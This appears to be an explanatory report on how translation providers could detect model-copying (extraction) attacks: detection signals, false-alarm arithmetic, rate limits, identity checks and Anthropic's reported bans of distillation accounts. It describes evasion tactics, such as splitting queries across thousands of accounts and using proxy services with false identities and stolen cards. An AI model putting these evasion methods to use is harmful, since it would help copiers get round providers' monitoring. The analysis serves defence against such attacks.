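The text a real customer sends to a translation service differs from the service's overall traffic. A law firm sends contracts and an online shop sends descriptions of shoes, so both would look unusual compared with the average. An attacker who sends a broad mix of news, debates and web pages, as Wallace and colleagues did, might look more normal than either. The provider could compare each customer's queries with their earlier ones, but this wouldn't work for new accounts.

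The other signs of copying are common among honest translation customers too.

| Sign of copying | Honest customer who also shows it |
|---|---|
| Large volume | A company translating its archive or website |
| Narrow range of topics | A patent office or a maker of medical devices |
| Repeated structure | An online shop with thousands of product pages |
| Linked accounts | A business whose departments share a payment card |

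A language-model provider can look for repeated instructions that ask the model to explain its reasoning. A request to a dedicated translation service contains only the text and the two languages, so there may be no instruction to examine. A translation provider could check for well-known public datasets such as WMT14, but researchers also send these to compare translation systems.

Monitoring should work better against someone who searches for mistranslations directly on the service. TransFool, for example, sends dozens of near-identical versions of one sentence in a row. Few honest customers do that, except when editing a draft. PRADA's original idea may suit this kind of attack better than it suits copying.

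### How many alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a translation service has one million accounts and 100 of them are copying it. Give the detector the best rates that Liu and colleagues found, so that it catches every attacker and wrongly flags 0.3% of honest customers:

- attackers flagged: 100
- honest customers flagged: 0.3% of 999,900, or about 3,000
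- share of alarms that are correct: 100 / 3,100, or about 3%

About 97% of the flagged customers would be honest. If the false-alarm rate were 10% because many honest customers send specialised text, the service would flag about 100,000 honest customers, and only one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

Heavy users would suffer most. An account that fills 100 windows a month gets 100 chances to trigger a false alarm. If each has a probability of 0.3% and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

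1 − 0.997^100 ≈ 26%

So a quarter of the service's largest honest customers could come under suspicion every month.

A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose 80% of attackers share a payment method with other suspicious accounts, but only 1% of honest customers do. Requiring both signs would reduce the 3,100 flagged accounts to 80 attackers and about 30 honest customers, so 73% of the alarms would be correct. The service would miss 20 attackers, but its staff could realistically check about 110 accounts by hand.

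The agencies advise altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, which would let a translation service limit costly defences to a few accounts. But if the service relied on the detector alone, about 97% of the altered translations would go to honest customers, assuming flagged accounts use the service about equally. Liu and colleagues recommend that a person review each case before the provider acts, and that customers be able to appeal.

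Splitting an attack across accounts makes it harder to detect. If an attacker spread 4.5 million sentences over 24,000 accounts, the number in Anthropic's February report, each account would send about 188 sentences, too few to fill a 1,500-query window. The provider could pool all its traffic instead, but on a service that translates 100 million sentences a day (again an invented figure), a month-long attack would make up only about 0.15% of the text.

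In principle, a larger window could reveal even this. The random variation in MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion as the window grows, while the attacker's signal shrinks with the square of their share of the traffic. Matching the detector's performance at a 5% share would therefore take a window about 1,100 times as large, or some 1.7 million queries. But honest traffic changes from day to day, and an election or a football tournament could easily shift the mix of topics by more than the attacker does. The provider would do better to group accounts by payment details or internet addresses and then test the text from each group.

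### What limits and identity checks cost an attacker

A provider can make copying slower or more expensive without detecting it. With a limit of 10 million characters a month, one account would need more than five years to translate the 641 million characters that Wallace and colleagues used, but an attacker with 65 accounts could finish in a month. An honest shop translating 50,000 product descriptions of 500 characters each would also exceed the limit, since it would need 25 million characters. Strict limits therefore hurt the customers who pay the most, unless the provider raises them for businesses it has checked.

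How useful a limit is depends on how much another account costs. Google's free allowance of 500,000 characters a month is worth $10 at its standard price. If every new account received it, 1,282 accounts could translate the whole text in a month without paying translation fees. If each fake account cost $2, an invented figure, the attacker would spend $2,564 instead of Google's normal price of $12,803. An identity check that raised the cost to $50 per account would bring the total to $64,100, making it much cheaper to use one account and pay the normal price.

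That wouldn't prevent the copying, since $12,803 is not much for a competitor. But it would put all the traffic in one account, where the provider could see the volume and ask the customer about it. The provider would also have a name on record, which would help if it later found its watermark in a rival's system.

Large attackers seem able to obtain new accounts quickly. Anthropic says that proxy services create them with false identities and stolen payment cards. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. Anthropic now requires some suspicious customers to verify their identity, and tries to trace accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

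Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. It also says it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. These figures are the company's own and cover changes to the model as well as account checks. A provider can count only the copying it detects, so the measured amount would also fall if copiers got better at hiding.

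Some copiers may have switched to other services. The anonymous sources in the October report said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI. An attacker who wants German translations can similarly choose between Google, Microsoft and DeepL. If the companies shared information about suspicious accounts, as the US agencies recommend, an attacker banned by one would find it harder to start again with another. They would probably have to share payment and network details rather than customers' texts, because some, including DeepL, promise to delete the texts after translating them.
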